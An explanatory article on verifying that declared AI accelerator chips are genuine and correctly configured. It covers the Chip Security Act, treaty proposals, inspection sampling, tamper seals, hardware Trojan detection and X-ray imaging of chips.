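# Verifying that an AI chip is the one declared: protocols, testing and laboratory requirements

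## What a chip declaration claims and how it could be false

AI chip verification means checking whether the processors in a data centre match what their owner has told a government or treaty body. These processors, called accelerators, carry out many multiplications in parallel and do nearly all the work of training and running large AI models. Only a few companies design them, they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and the largest models need thousands at once, so regulators find them easier to count than software or researchers. A law, licence scheme or treaty that regulates them (a regime, for short) usually begins with a declaration, in which the owner states which chips it holds, how they are set up and what limits they operate within. The verifier has to find out whether the declaration is true. Technical papers call the owner the prover.

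In a fairly simple declaration, a data centre operator might list 10,000 accelerators of one model, give a serial number for each, name the firmware version they all run, and state that none can exchange data with chips outside its own server faster than an agreed rate. The cap is meant to make the chips poor at training a large model together, which requires them to exchange results constantly, while leaving them useful for smaller jobs.

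In a chip declaration, the owner makes three claims: what the chips are (identity), how they are set up (configuration) and what they will not do (operating limits). A verifier who confirms one of these still knows nothing about the other two.

### Three claims and the ways to falsify them

A declaration of a chip's identity contains two claims. The first is that the chip is an accelerator of a particular model, which is true of any genuine unit of that model. The second is that the chip is one specific unit, identified by its serial number, such as the one that left the factory in March and that an inspector saw last year.

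An owner can falsely declare a chip's model by substitution, which means presenting one chip, or its answers, in place of another. The crudest form is relabelling. The chip's working silicon, called the die, is sealed in a package with its high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. A visitor sees only the outside of the package, or more often a metal heat sink on top of it, and a label printed there doesn't prove which die is inside.

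Whether an owner would overstate or understate a chip's performance depends on the regime. Under export controls, an owner may want to send the declared chips elsewhere and leave something cheaper in the racks under their serial numbers, such as an older model or a broken board. Under a cap on total computing power, an owner may want to declare a powerful chip as a weaker one. Testing whether a chip is at least as fast as declared detects overstatement but not understatement, because the owner can make a fast chip run slowly.

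The claim about the individual unit matters most when an owner could show the same hardware twice. Suppose a company declares 5,000 chips at each of two sites but owns only 5,000 in all, and trucks them from one site to the other between inspections. Every chip is the declared model, so a check on the model passes at both sites. Only a verifier who can tell individual units apart will notice the reuse. The verifier also needs this ability to notice if someone replaces a chip that inspectors opened and found clean with a modified one that looks identical.

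Configuration covers everything that someone can still set once the chip's design is final: firmware, enabled units, memory and connections. These settings can greatly change a chip's value. The full die of Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 144 compute units, and Nvidia sold one version with 132 enabled and another with 114. Manufacturers commonly make such choices permanent with one-time fuses, microscopic links on the die that the factory burns through and nobody can restore. Each fuse stores one bit, and a group of them can also hold a secret key or record the oldest firmware version the chip will accept.

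Firmware is the low-level software that starts with the chip and manages its power, clock speed, memory and links. It is much easier to change than a fuse. An owner might load altered firmware that reports the declared version number, return to an older, genuine version with a known flaw, or run the declared firmware during the check and replace it afterwards.

An operating limit, unlike a configuration, is a claim about how a chip is used over time. For the H800, its version of the H100 for the Chinese market, Nvidia cut chip-to-chip bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to stay under the US export threshold at the time. Verifying a cap like that would mean checking that nobody had lifted or bypassed it. An owner can bypass the cap by moving data over links it doesn't cover, so the limit can fail even when the firmware is exactly as declared. Caps on total computation are even harder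 to verify because they need a count that the owner cannot reset.

A relay can defeat checks of all three claims. If the verifier tests the chip over a network, a relay can forward each query to another machine, perhaps a genuine chip of the declared model in another building, and return that machine's response as its own. Every response is then correct but comes from a chip other than the one being verified.

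Checks on declared chips cannot find undeclared ones. All 10,000 units on the list could pass every test while another 2,000 run in a warehouse that appears on no list. Finding those takes sales records, power consumption data, intelligence or disclosure by an employee. Good identity checks still help in limited ways. If the manufacturer's records show 12,000 units sold to an owner who declares 10,000, the verifier knows to ask about the other 2,000. A chip found in the wrong country can also be traced to the declaration it went missing from.

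### The cryptography in plain words

Checks on a chip's identity and configuration use a few cryptographic tools, including hashes. A hash is a short string, often 256 bits long, that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file gives an entirely different hash, and for the hash functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A verifier can therefore check a chip's firmware against the approved version by comparing their hashes.

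A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key. A certificate is a signed statement about who a public key belongs to. A chip's manufacturer signs its certificate to vouch that the matching private key is inside a genuine chip. A nonce is a new random number that the verifier picks and uses only once.

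The verifier sends the chip a nonce. The chip computes the hash of its firmware, signs the nonce and the hash together, and sends back the result with its certificate. If the signature, hash and certificate all check out, some device holding the chip's private key produced the answer after the verifier chose the nonce, because a recording of an earlier answer would contain the wrong nonce. This does not prove that the key has stayed inside the chip, or that the circuit computing the hash reported the true hash of the firmware.

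Any check, cryptographic or physical, can be wrong in two ways. The false accept rate is the share of wrongly declared chips that pass, and the false alarm rate is the share of correctly declared chips that fail. Adjusting a test to lower one rate usually raises the other. In the example, even a false alarm rate of 1% would put about 100 correctly declared chips under suspicion in every full round of 10,000.

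### The US Chip Security Act

An export authority would want such checks to know that chips sold abroad have stayed where the licence allows. A domestic regulator might want them as a condition for running a large data centre, and a treaty body would need them to tell each member that the others are complying. Owners also have a use for them. The findings in the original U.S. House bill for the *Chip Security Act* (2025) include the hope that such mechanisms would allow looser export rules and larger shipments to partner countries.

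That bill is the closest any of this has come to law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026); wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page gives the vote as 42 to 0. Huizenga then offered the bill as an addition to the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. The details below come from that amendment, and the text Congress enacts may differ.

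The amendment would make the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that leaves the United States or changes hands abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary names. The definition is broad. It takes in software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and lists four kinds:

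- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity the Secretary finds reliable, that all the chips are accounted for, provided that the US company keeps continuous and secure control of them
- location checks in which the chip responds to a "ping" from a trusted server
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that no diversion has taken place

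"Attestation" here means a statement by a company. Engineers use the word for a signed report that a device produces about its own identity, firmware and settings, which is a different kind of evidence with different weaknesses. A regime could satisfy the amendment without any such reports from chips.

Of the three claims, the amendment depends mainly on identity, because it concerns where individual chips are. An inventory that cannot tell units apart can count the same chip twice, and a ping is of little use unless the chip that responds is the one on the list. Configuration and operating limits are barely relevant. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, or to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It covers only products for data centres and does not apply to chips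 inside the United States.

Within 210 days of enactment, the Secretary would report to Congress on candidate mechanisms. The Secretary would propose regulations within 270 days of enactment, and issue a final rule and put the requirement into force within a year. The Secretary would also assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, repeat that assessment annually for three more years, and could require the stronger mechanisms up to two years after completing the assessment. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027 and the stronger one might come as late as the end of 2030. The Secretary may waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and conflict with national security interests, but must first find that other export powers have not dealt with the foreign competition. The Secretary must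 also give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver, with figures.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the March committee text with the original and found much longer deadlines. The original made the first requirement due in 180 days and obliged the Secretary to impose the stronger mechanisms, which the March text only permits. The June text is looser still. Under the March text, the final rule "includes" a duty to report chips whose mechanism fails to confirm their location, while the June text says it "may include" one. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, which gives an owner time to move hardware before the auditors arrive. The objection has force, because the trucks in the two-site example depend on knowing when audits will happen. Without a register of each exported chip's location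 and end user, there is no declaration to check against, and Rehman's last complaint is that the Secretary may keep such a register but does not have to.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected on other grounds in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a later MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill. But Foster said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence, verified before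 the chip can connect.

Foster's account, if accurate, answers the objection that a location feature is infeasible, but not the objection that it is untested. A company may be able to build the feature without knowing how often it would pass a smuggled chip. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programmes. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that this includes making Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software, which customers use to monitor their chips across sites, compulsory for neoclouds (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Wide use would show whether the software is practical, but not how well it works when the customer running it wants to deceive, which is the case the law is meant to address.

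The bill's prospects are good. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the defence package. All three are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), released on 8 December. Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). However, the House and the Senate each released a version of the defence bill that day, and the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) suggests that the two did not fully agree.

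### What the treaty proposals would need

Proposals for international agreements would require far more than the Act does, because they restrict what chips do as well as where they are. The most demanding is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and have it monitored. Such a scheme depends on all three claims, because the verifier has to know which chips exist, that nobody has altered them, and roughly how much computation each has done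 and for what.

Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford surveyed a wider range of possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They concluded that states could verify many of them without speculative advances in technology. That conclusion is optimistic, because a good part of the technology they treat as non-speculative still has to be built.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers for catching violations, so that a cheat who evades one still faces the rest. They concede that many of the technologies these layers require have yet to be built or stress-tested. The first layer is the security features inside the chips, the next two are separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the last three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Even the attached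 devices depend on the chip's identity being established first, because a device attached to the wrong chip would give accurate readings of that chip and not the declared one.

### Who might cheat, and when

How good a check has to be depends on who is trying to beat it. The least capable adversary is a smuggler or dishonest reseller, who has money, shell companies and physical possession of the goods, but usually not much engineering skill. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing his company's chips are being smuggled into China. The Business Times reports that US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, was involved. The company has denied wrongdoing.

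A data centre operator is a harder opponent. It has undisturbed access to the chips for years, controls the computers and networks around them, and can hire specialists. Insiders at the manufacturer are fewer but could do more damage, since one leaked signing key may undermine every chip that depends on it. A state is the most capable opponent. It can take chips apart under an electron microscope, order domestic companies to help, interfere with supply chains and decide which buildings inspectors may enter.

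Cost per chip matters as much as skill. A method that requires dismantling each chip might be affordable for one chip but far too expensive for 10,000, whereas using a stolen key costs about the same for one chip as for all of them. The House amendment therefore requires the second assessment to estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms "at-scale". That estimate is more useful than knowing only whether anyone can defeat them.

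Most of these adversaries would consider the consequences before cheating. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) describes a cryptographic model of such a party, which breaks the rules if it expects to get away with it and behaves if it is likely to be caught. A protocol built for this covert adversary must detect an attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor, but need not make cheating impossible.

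Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, L the loss if caught and p the probability of being caught. Cheating is profitable on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or equivalently when p is below G/(G + L). The amendment treats a violation as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. If a smuggler's profit is half the value of a shipment and the fine is the maximum, G is 0.5 and L is 2 times that value, so smuggling loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. Criminal penalties would lower this threshold, though it would be much higher for a shell company that never pays its fines.

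Deterrence of this kind has two limits. First, the verifier must be able to prove the cheating to others. If a test often fails honest chips, any cheater can claim that a failed result is a false alarm, so false alarms lower p in practice even when the equipment detects every fake. Second, the loss must be able to outweigh the gain. That is a reasonable assumption for a reseller, but a state that expected a decisive military advantage from breaking a treaty might put G so high that no realistic penalty would outweigh it. The verifier would then need to detect cheating with near certainty, and early enough for the other members to respond.

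The table lists the kinds of checks relevant to each claim. A fingerprint here is a measured pattern of manufacturing variation that distinguishes one chip from another.

| Claim | How it could be false | Checks that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: this model | A weaker or stronger chip under the declared label; another device answering | Physical inspection and imaging; attestation; timed challenges |
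| Identity: this individual chip | One chip shown under two serial numbers; a modified unit in place of a clean one | Serial numbers and seals; attestation with a key unique to the chip; fingerprints |
| Configuration | Altered or outdated firmware; extra units, memory or links in use | Attestation against published firmware hashes; inspection of boards and cables; timed challenges to memory |
| Operating limits | A cap lifted after the check, or bypassed by another route | Measurement of speed and traffic; inspection of cabling; usage counters the owner cannot reset |

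## Physical inspection: counting, seals and imaging

Physical checks range from reading the label on a server, which takes seconds, to photographing the circuits of a chip inside it, which takes days and destroys the chip. Most of what a verifier can do by hand falls between the two. Quick checks can generally cover every declared chip but are easy to fool, and the checks that are hard to fool take too much work to use on more than a few chips.

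### Registries and serial numbers

An inspector needs a list to compare with the chips in the racks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a registry in which owners tell a central regulator which AI chips they hold and where, and report any sales. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. New chips are easier to register than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and the registry can follow each chip from the factory. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, in November 2024, millions of AI chips were already in use and they knew of no central record of them. A new registry would have to rely on owners' declarations for much of that stock, and on intelligence work and whistleblowers to find the rest. They advise against relying on a search for secret data centres instead, because owners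 can too easily hide AI chips among ordinary computers.

Once the registry is running, inspectors can check an owner's stock against it. If an owner starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 600 and scraps 150, the inspector should find 10,450. Scrapping is the weak point, because an owner could report 150 working chips as burnt out and keep them without inspectors looking for them. A regime would need owners to hand over dead chips or destroy them in front of an inspector. It would also need the factory to record which die went into which package, and the server maker to record which package went onto which board. Otherwise an inspector could not tell from the number on a server's case which chips are inside.

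An on-site inspector can get a chip's serial number in two ways, and both are weak evidence. The inspector can read the printed number, but anyone with a label printer can copy it. The inspector can also run a command that makes the server list its accelerators, but the reply passes through firmware, drivers and an operating system that the owner controls, and a small change to any of them can alter the reply. With either number, the inspector can look up a record but can't prove that it belongs to the chip in the rack. The verifier can detect a copied number only by seeing it twice, so an owner who copies the number of a chip that never leaves a locked storeroom is unlikely to be caught.

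Serial numbers are still worth collecting because they let an inspector check the owner's declaration against individual chips. If the owner lists 10,000 serial numbers with a rack position for each, a single chip that is missing from its slot or has a number not on the list is enough to show that the declaration is wrong. No single chip could show that if the owner had declared only "10,000 accelerators".

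### Power accounting

A verifier can also compare a site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts at full load. Ten thousand of them would draw 14 megawatts. If the owner were running another 2,000 in the same building, the meter would show 16.8 megawatts, and the owner would have to explain the difference.

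Data centres seldom run at full load. If the declared chips are only 80% busy, they draw about 11.2 megawatts, and the 2,000 hidden chips bring the total to 14 megawatts, the same as the declared chips would draw at full load. Missing chips are as hard to detect, since 8,000 chips at full load draw about as much as 10,000 at 80%. The verifier could ask the owner to run every declared chip at full load at a time the verifier chooses. A shortfall in power would then show that chips are missing, but the expected total would not show that they are all present, because other equipment could be drawing the difference.

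Ansari (2026) similarly concludes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators could use power meters today for coarse detection, but that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. No published study gives a false positive rate for detecting training this way. Ansari's example is BLOOM, a language model whose training consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. This is about 1% of the load of the 14-megawatt site and could easily be hidden by ordinary daily variation. For closer accounting, a verifier would need trusted sensors and a good model of how much power a given job should use on given hardware, both of which Baker and colleagues list as unsolved research problems.

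Power accounting is therefore best at catching large discrepancies. If a site declares 1,000 chips but draws enough power for 10,000, the discrepancy is clear whatever the error rate. Power accounting provides almost no evidence about whether a particular chip is the declared one.

### How many chips to inspect

Checking all 10,000 chips by hand is slow, so inspectors would normally check a random sample, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Suppose that m of the N declared chips are false, and the inspector picks n at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, of which C(N − m, n) contain no false chip. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

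1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n).

If 100 chips in a batch of 10,000 are false, inspecting a sample of 294 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 10 are false, the inspector needs to sample about 2,590. If only one is false, the sample must be 9,500, because the chance of finding it equals the share of chips inspected.

The number of chips an inspector must sample depends mostly on the share that are false, not on the size of the site. In a data centre of 100,000 chips with 1,000 false ones, a random sample of 298 gives a 95% chance of including at least one false chip. Sampling is therefore better suited to detecting cheating that is large relative to an owner's holdings than to detecting a fixed number of false chips. The MIRI treaty draft sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s, and if 16 chips out of 10,000 were false, an inspector would have to check about 1,700 to have the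 same chance of finding one.

Deterrence requires a much smaller sample. The smuggler in the earlier example loses money on average once the chance of detection passes 20%, and if 100 of the 10,000 chips were false, checking 23 would be enough to pass that threshold. A few dozen checks might discourage a reseller, while a treaty partner who fears a secret military project would want thousands.

All these figures assume that examining a false chip always exposes it. If the check catches only half of the false chips examined, the sample has to grow from 294 to about 590. If it catches none, as when an owner has copied the labels well, no sample is large enough. If the check also wrongly flags 1% of correctly declared chips, an inspector who examines 294 of them will flag about three on average and has a 95% chance of flagging at least one, so an honest owner would fail nearly every visit. The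 verifier therefore needs a slower and more reliable second check for flagged chips before accusing anyone.

### Why visits must be unpredictable

The formula also assumes that the owner cannot tell which chips the inspector will choose. If the serial numbers in the sample leak before the inspection, the owner needs only 294 genuine chips in the right slots, and the other 9,706 can be anything. So the verifier should draw the sample after the owner has submitted the list, and reveal it at the racks. Some of the sample should come from the list, to find missing chips, and some from the racks, to find undeclared ones.

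The inspection date needs the same protection. Suppose the company that trucks the same 5,000 chips between two sites always has them at one or the other. If inspectors choose a site at random and arrive without notice, they have a 50% chance of finding an empty hall on each visit, and a 97% chance of catching the company within five visits. If they give the company enough notice to load the trucks and drive across, the chance falls to zero however many visits they make. Inspectors can also catch the company by visiting both sites at the same time, which takes only one round.

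If chips could be removed between surprise visits, used for forbidden work and returned before the next visit, Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras trained on the chips and controls around the perimeter. They also suggest moving chips into a small number of facilities, which would leave fewer entrances to monitor and need not change who owns or uses the chips. Both measures demand a lot of chip owners. An owner might accept an inspector twice a year but refuse a permanent camera in a hall where it could record commercial secrets.

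### Seals and enclosures

A tamper-evident seal is a cheaper way to cover the time between visits. It won't keep anyone out of a server, but it should make it obvious afterwards that someone has opened it. If inspectors examined a chip thoroughly in March and sealed its server, they need only examine the seal in September. But if they mistook a false chip for the declared one in March, an intact seal would only indicate that the false chip is still there.

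The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has used seals for decades. Its traditional seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Staff record the random marks inside each cap before issuing it. An inspector later cuts the wire and takes the cap back to headquarters, where technicians compare the marks with the record. Because that is slow, the agency also uses seals that inspectors can read on the spot. In one design, closing the seal cuts some strands of a fibre-optic cable at random, so each seal has its own pattern of light, which the inspector photographs. An electronic design sends pulses of light round a fibre loop and logs the time whenever somebody opens the loop.

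Seals have a mixed record. When North Korea cut the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site in December 2002, other governments knew within days, so the seals provided evidence of tampering. They did not stop North Korea from expelling the inspectors and restarting its reactor. Because North Korea acted openly, the case is a poor test of whether seals reveal secret tampering. In the 1990s, security researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico studied 94 seal designs, some commercial and some developed by the US government, and found quick and cheap ways to defeat every one. A regime should assume that a skilled owner with months of privacy can do the same to any seal that nobody has seriously tried to defeat.

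Technicians in a data centre have to open servers all the time to replace failed parts, whereas stored nuclear fuel rarely needs such access. At eight accelerators per server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. If every repair breaks a seal, the verifier will soon have a long list of legitimate breaks, among which an illicit one could go unnoticed. Having an inspector at each repair would solve this but would require many inspectors.

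An enclosure goes further than a seal because it surrounds the hardware, so the owner cannot reach the chip without damaging a surface that the verifier can examine. Some proposals would have the enclosure disable the chip when it detects an intrusion. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version containing the accelerator and a small secure processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that someone still has to design and manufacture. Ansari argues that regulators should aim for the kind of tamper evidence the IAEA relies on rather than wait for perfect protection. That seems right if the regime's members would act on a broken seal, since the seal is of little use otherwise.

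### Looking inside the silicon

Inspectors cannot confirm from counts or seals that the die under the heat sink was the declared one to begin with. They have to examine the die itself, and how closely depends on the kind of fraud they suspect.

Telling accelerator models apart should not need much magnification, because their dies differ in size and in the placement of memory, compute units and connections, and these blocks are usually large. Silicon lets some infrared light through, and X-rays penetrate further. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, put the resolution of commercial X-ray scanners at between 300 nanometres and 1 micrometre, which is too coarse to show transistors but far finer than needed to show the outline of a block. Such a scan could plausibly reveal an older die under a newer label without harming the chip, though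 someone would have to demonstrate this on a packaged accelerator.

A small, deliberate change to the circuit, called a hardware Trojan, is much harder to find. It might disable a security check or leak a secret key. This matters to a verifier because the chip's reports about itself depend on its circuits working as designed. A chip's logic consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one simple operation, such as inverting a signal. A design contains hundreds of thousands of these cells or more, arranged in rows with empty filler cells in the gaps. Replacing a few cells with others can change what the chip does.

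*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of whether inspectors can find such swaps. The team had the design files for four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres from oldest to newest. One member, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips for his doctorate. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that he could not alter the finished chips, so he changed each design file to differ from its chip in ten places. The rest of the team then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

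Puschner and colleagues milled each chip open from the back, etched away the silicon and photographed the lowest layer of circuitry with a scanning electron microscope, which forms an image with a beam of electrons instead of light. Software stitched thousands of pictures together, lined them up with the design file and cut out the image of each cell. Where the file showed filler, the software checked for vias, the tiny vertical connections found in working cells. It compared each of the other cells with a picture of a cell that had the same name in the file. Every chip had four added cells and six replaced ones.

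| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False positives | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

Finding 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is a strong result, and a verifier who only wants to know whether a chip was altered needs to find just one. But all three misses were on the newest chip, as were most of the 517 false positives. Dirt caused some of the false positives, because a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres. The university suggests that a clean room and a microscope built for chips would help.

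The areas imaged were also tiny. Puschner and colleagues photographed less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip in 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100 die, which measures 814 square millimetres, and the H100's smaller features would require sharper images. The software also wrongly flagged about one cell in 4,000 on the 28-nanometre chip. If an H100 contained a billion cells, a guess based on its 80 billion transistors, analysts would have to examine about 245,000 places by eye. In practice, inspectors would have to examine only the most important parts, such as the circuits that hold the chip's keys and start its firmware checks.

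### Changes that leave almost no trace

This experiment did not show whether the three misses were due to poor pictures, which better equipment would fix, or to the cells themselves. To find out, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples to average out the noise and reduced the result to a map of its vias. They then scored every pair of cells with the same width but different functions by the share of vias that matched.

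On the original test, their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. It also cut the false positives for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres and from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres. At 40 nanometres they rose slightly, from 11 to 16. At 65 nanometres, where the software mistook bright spots in the images for vias, they rose from 6 to more than 5,000. The analysis ran on a laptop in about a day or less per chip, so imaging the chip under the microscope is still the slower step.

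More importantly, some cells cannot be told apart in these images at all. The 28-nanometre set had five pairs of cells with different functions but identical vias. The 90- and 40-nanometre sets had one such pair each, and the most similar pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97 out of 1. Most of these pairs were a cell and its inverse, which gives the opposite output. Puschner's team chose its replacement cells at random, but a competent attacker would choose lookalikes. Dorschel and colleagues worked out on paper how such swaps could disable a small open-source processor's privilege checks, which stop ordinary programs from reaching protected memory. The attack needed three swapped cells at 65 nanometres and two at 28.

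So better microscopes will help, but they will not close this gap by themselves. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to widen in newer generations, although they had only one set of cells from each. The chip's designer can help by leaving the nine cell types in those five pairs out of the design, so that any lookalike an attacker inserted would stand out from its surroundings. In the 28-nanometre design, this increased area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. A regime could ask for this in future accelerators, but it is too late to change those already deployed.

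An attacker who controls the factory can also leave the cells where they are and change the doping, the traces of other elements added to silicon to control how it conducts. Changing the doping in the right place can leave a transistor permanently on or off, or make it leak information, without altering the shapes that an inspector compares. *CRESS* (2026) describes a published attack of this kind that changes only one layer of the design and lets the attacker recover an encryption key from the chip's power use. According to *CRESS*, a scanning electron microscope cannot detect the change.

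Electron microscopes can show how a chip is doped. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes a technique called passive voltage contrast, in which differently doped regions charge differently under the electron beam and so appear lighter or darker. The technique works but is slow, and a chip has millions of transistors or more. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls detection possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, and reports that good images of the layer where wires meet transistors cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer. Dorschel and colleagues also accept that the method can work, but expect uniformly good pictures of a whole die to be costly. An inspector could probably check the doping of a particular circuit they already suspected, but could not survey a whole accelerator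 this way.

How much this matters depends on who made the chip. A smuggler or data centre operator cannot change the doping or the cells of a finished chip, and neither can most states if the chip came from a factory abroad. It would be a serious concern in a treaty between states that make their own accelerators.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays can show fine detail without stripping the chip layer by layer. The leading method is ptychography. A beam scans the sample in small overlapping steps, a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each one, and a computer works out the image that would produce those patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nanometres on a modern commercial chip, down from 15 in 2017. The Swiss team achieved this by finding that the beam wobbled slightly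 and replacing each long exposure with many short ones that software could sort by beam position.

X-ray imaging at a resolution of 4 nanometres can show the transistors of a current chip, but only in a very small sample. This one was less than 5 micrometres across, and the Paul Scherrer Institute notes that it was cut out of the chip with a focused ion beam. The X-rays left the sample intact, but preparing it damaged the chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), and an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce that to one. Covering a whole H100 die would take more than 40 million such samples, which is over 4,000 years of beam time even at an hour each.

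Larger samples give coarser images. *LamNI* describes an instrument that tilts the chip in the beam, so the chip can stay flat and in one piece. The instrument can cover 12 by 12 millimetres by stitching scans together. In its first demonstration, on a chip of the 16-nanometre generation, it achieved a resolution of 18.9 nanometres over a patch about 50 micrometres wide. Reconstructing the image can also take a long time. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, scanning a piece of circuit 25 by 93 micrometres took 12.5 hours, and one step of the conventional reconstruction took another 362 hours on eight processors that are now several generations old.

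These instruments need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, which few inspectors will have access to. Fonseca and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built a laboratory version around an electron microscope. It resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometres in a chip of the 130-nanometre generation, which dates from around 2001. Imaging a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 with their previous detector, and they calculate that two hours would have been enough. Here too, most of the chip had to be ground away first. Synchrotron work has also continued on modest chips. The chip in *BeST* (2026), from November, was a 40-nanometre microcontroller that the experimenters first thinned from the back. Aidukas and colleagues (2025), who include the team behind the 4-nanometre record, write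 in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that high-resolution X-ray methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They are working on faster scans that exploit the regular, layered structure of chips.

### What an image can be compared with

Current accelerators are hard to inspect with any of these methods. Even a perfect image of the processor would not show the memory stacks beside it or the layer of wiring on which they all sit. The inner dies of a stack can't be examined without taking the stack apart. Some of the newest manufacturing processes also run power wiring across the back of the die, the side from which Puschner and colleagues took their images.

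Inspectors also need something to compare an image with. They could use the maker's design file, but this is among the most valuable secrets a chip company has, and a foreign maker might refuse to hand it over or supply an altered one. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of Trojans. Baker and colleagues want to check a scanned layout against the human-readable description from which engineers generated it, but they list this too as an open problem. Inspectors could instead use a reference chip of known origin, but matching images would show only that the two chips are alike, so somebody would first have to establish that the reference is clean. Both sides would also have to trust the microscope and its software.

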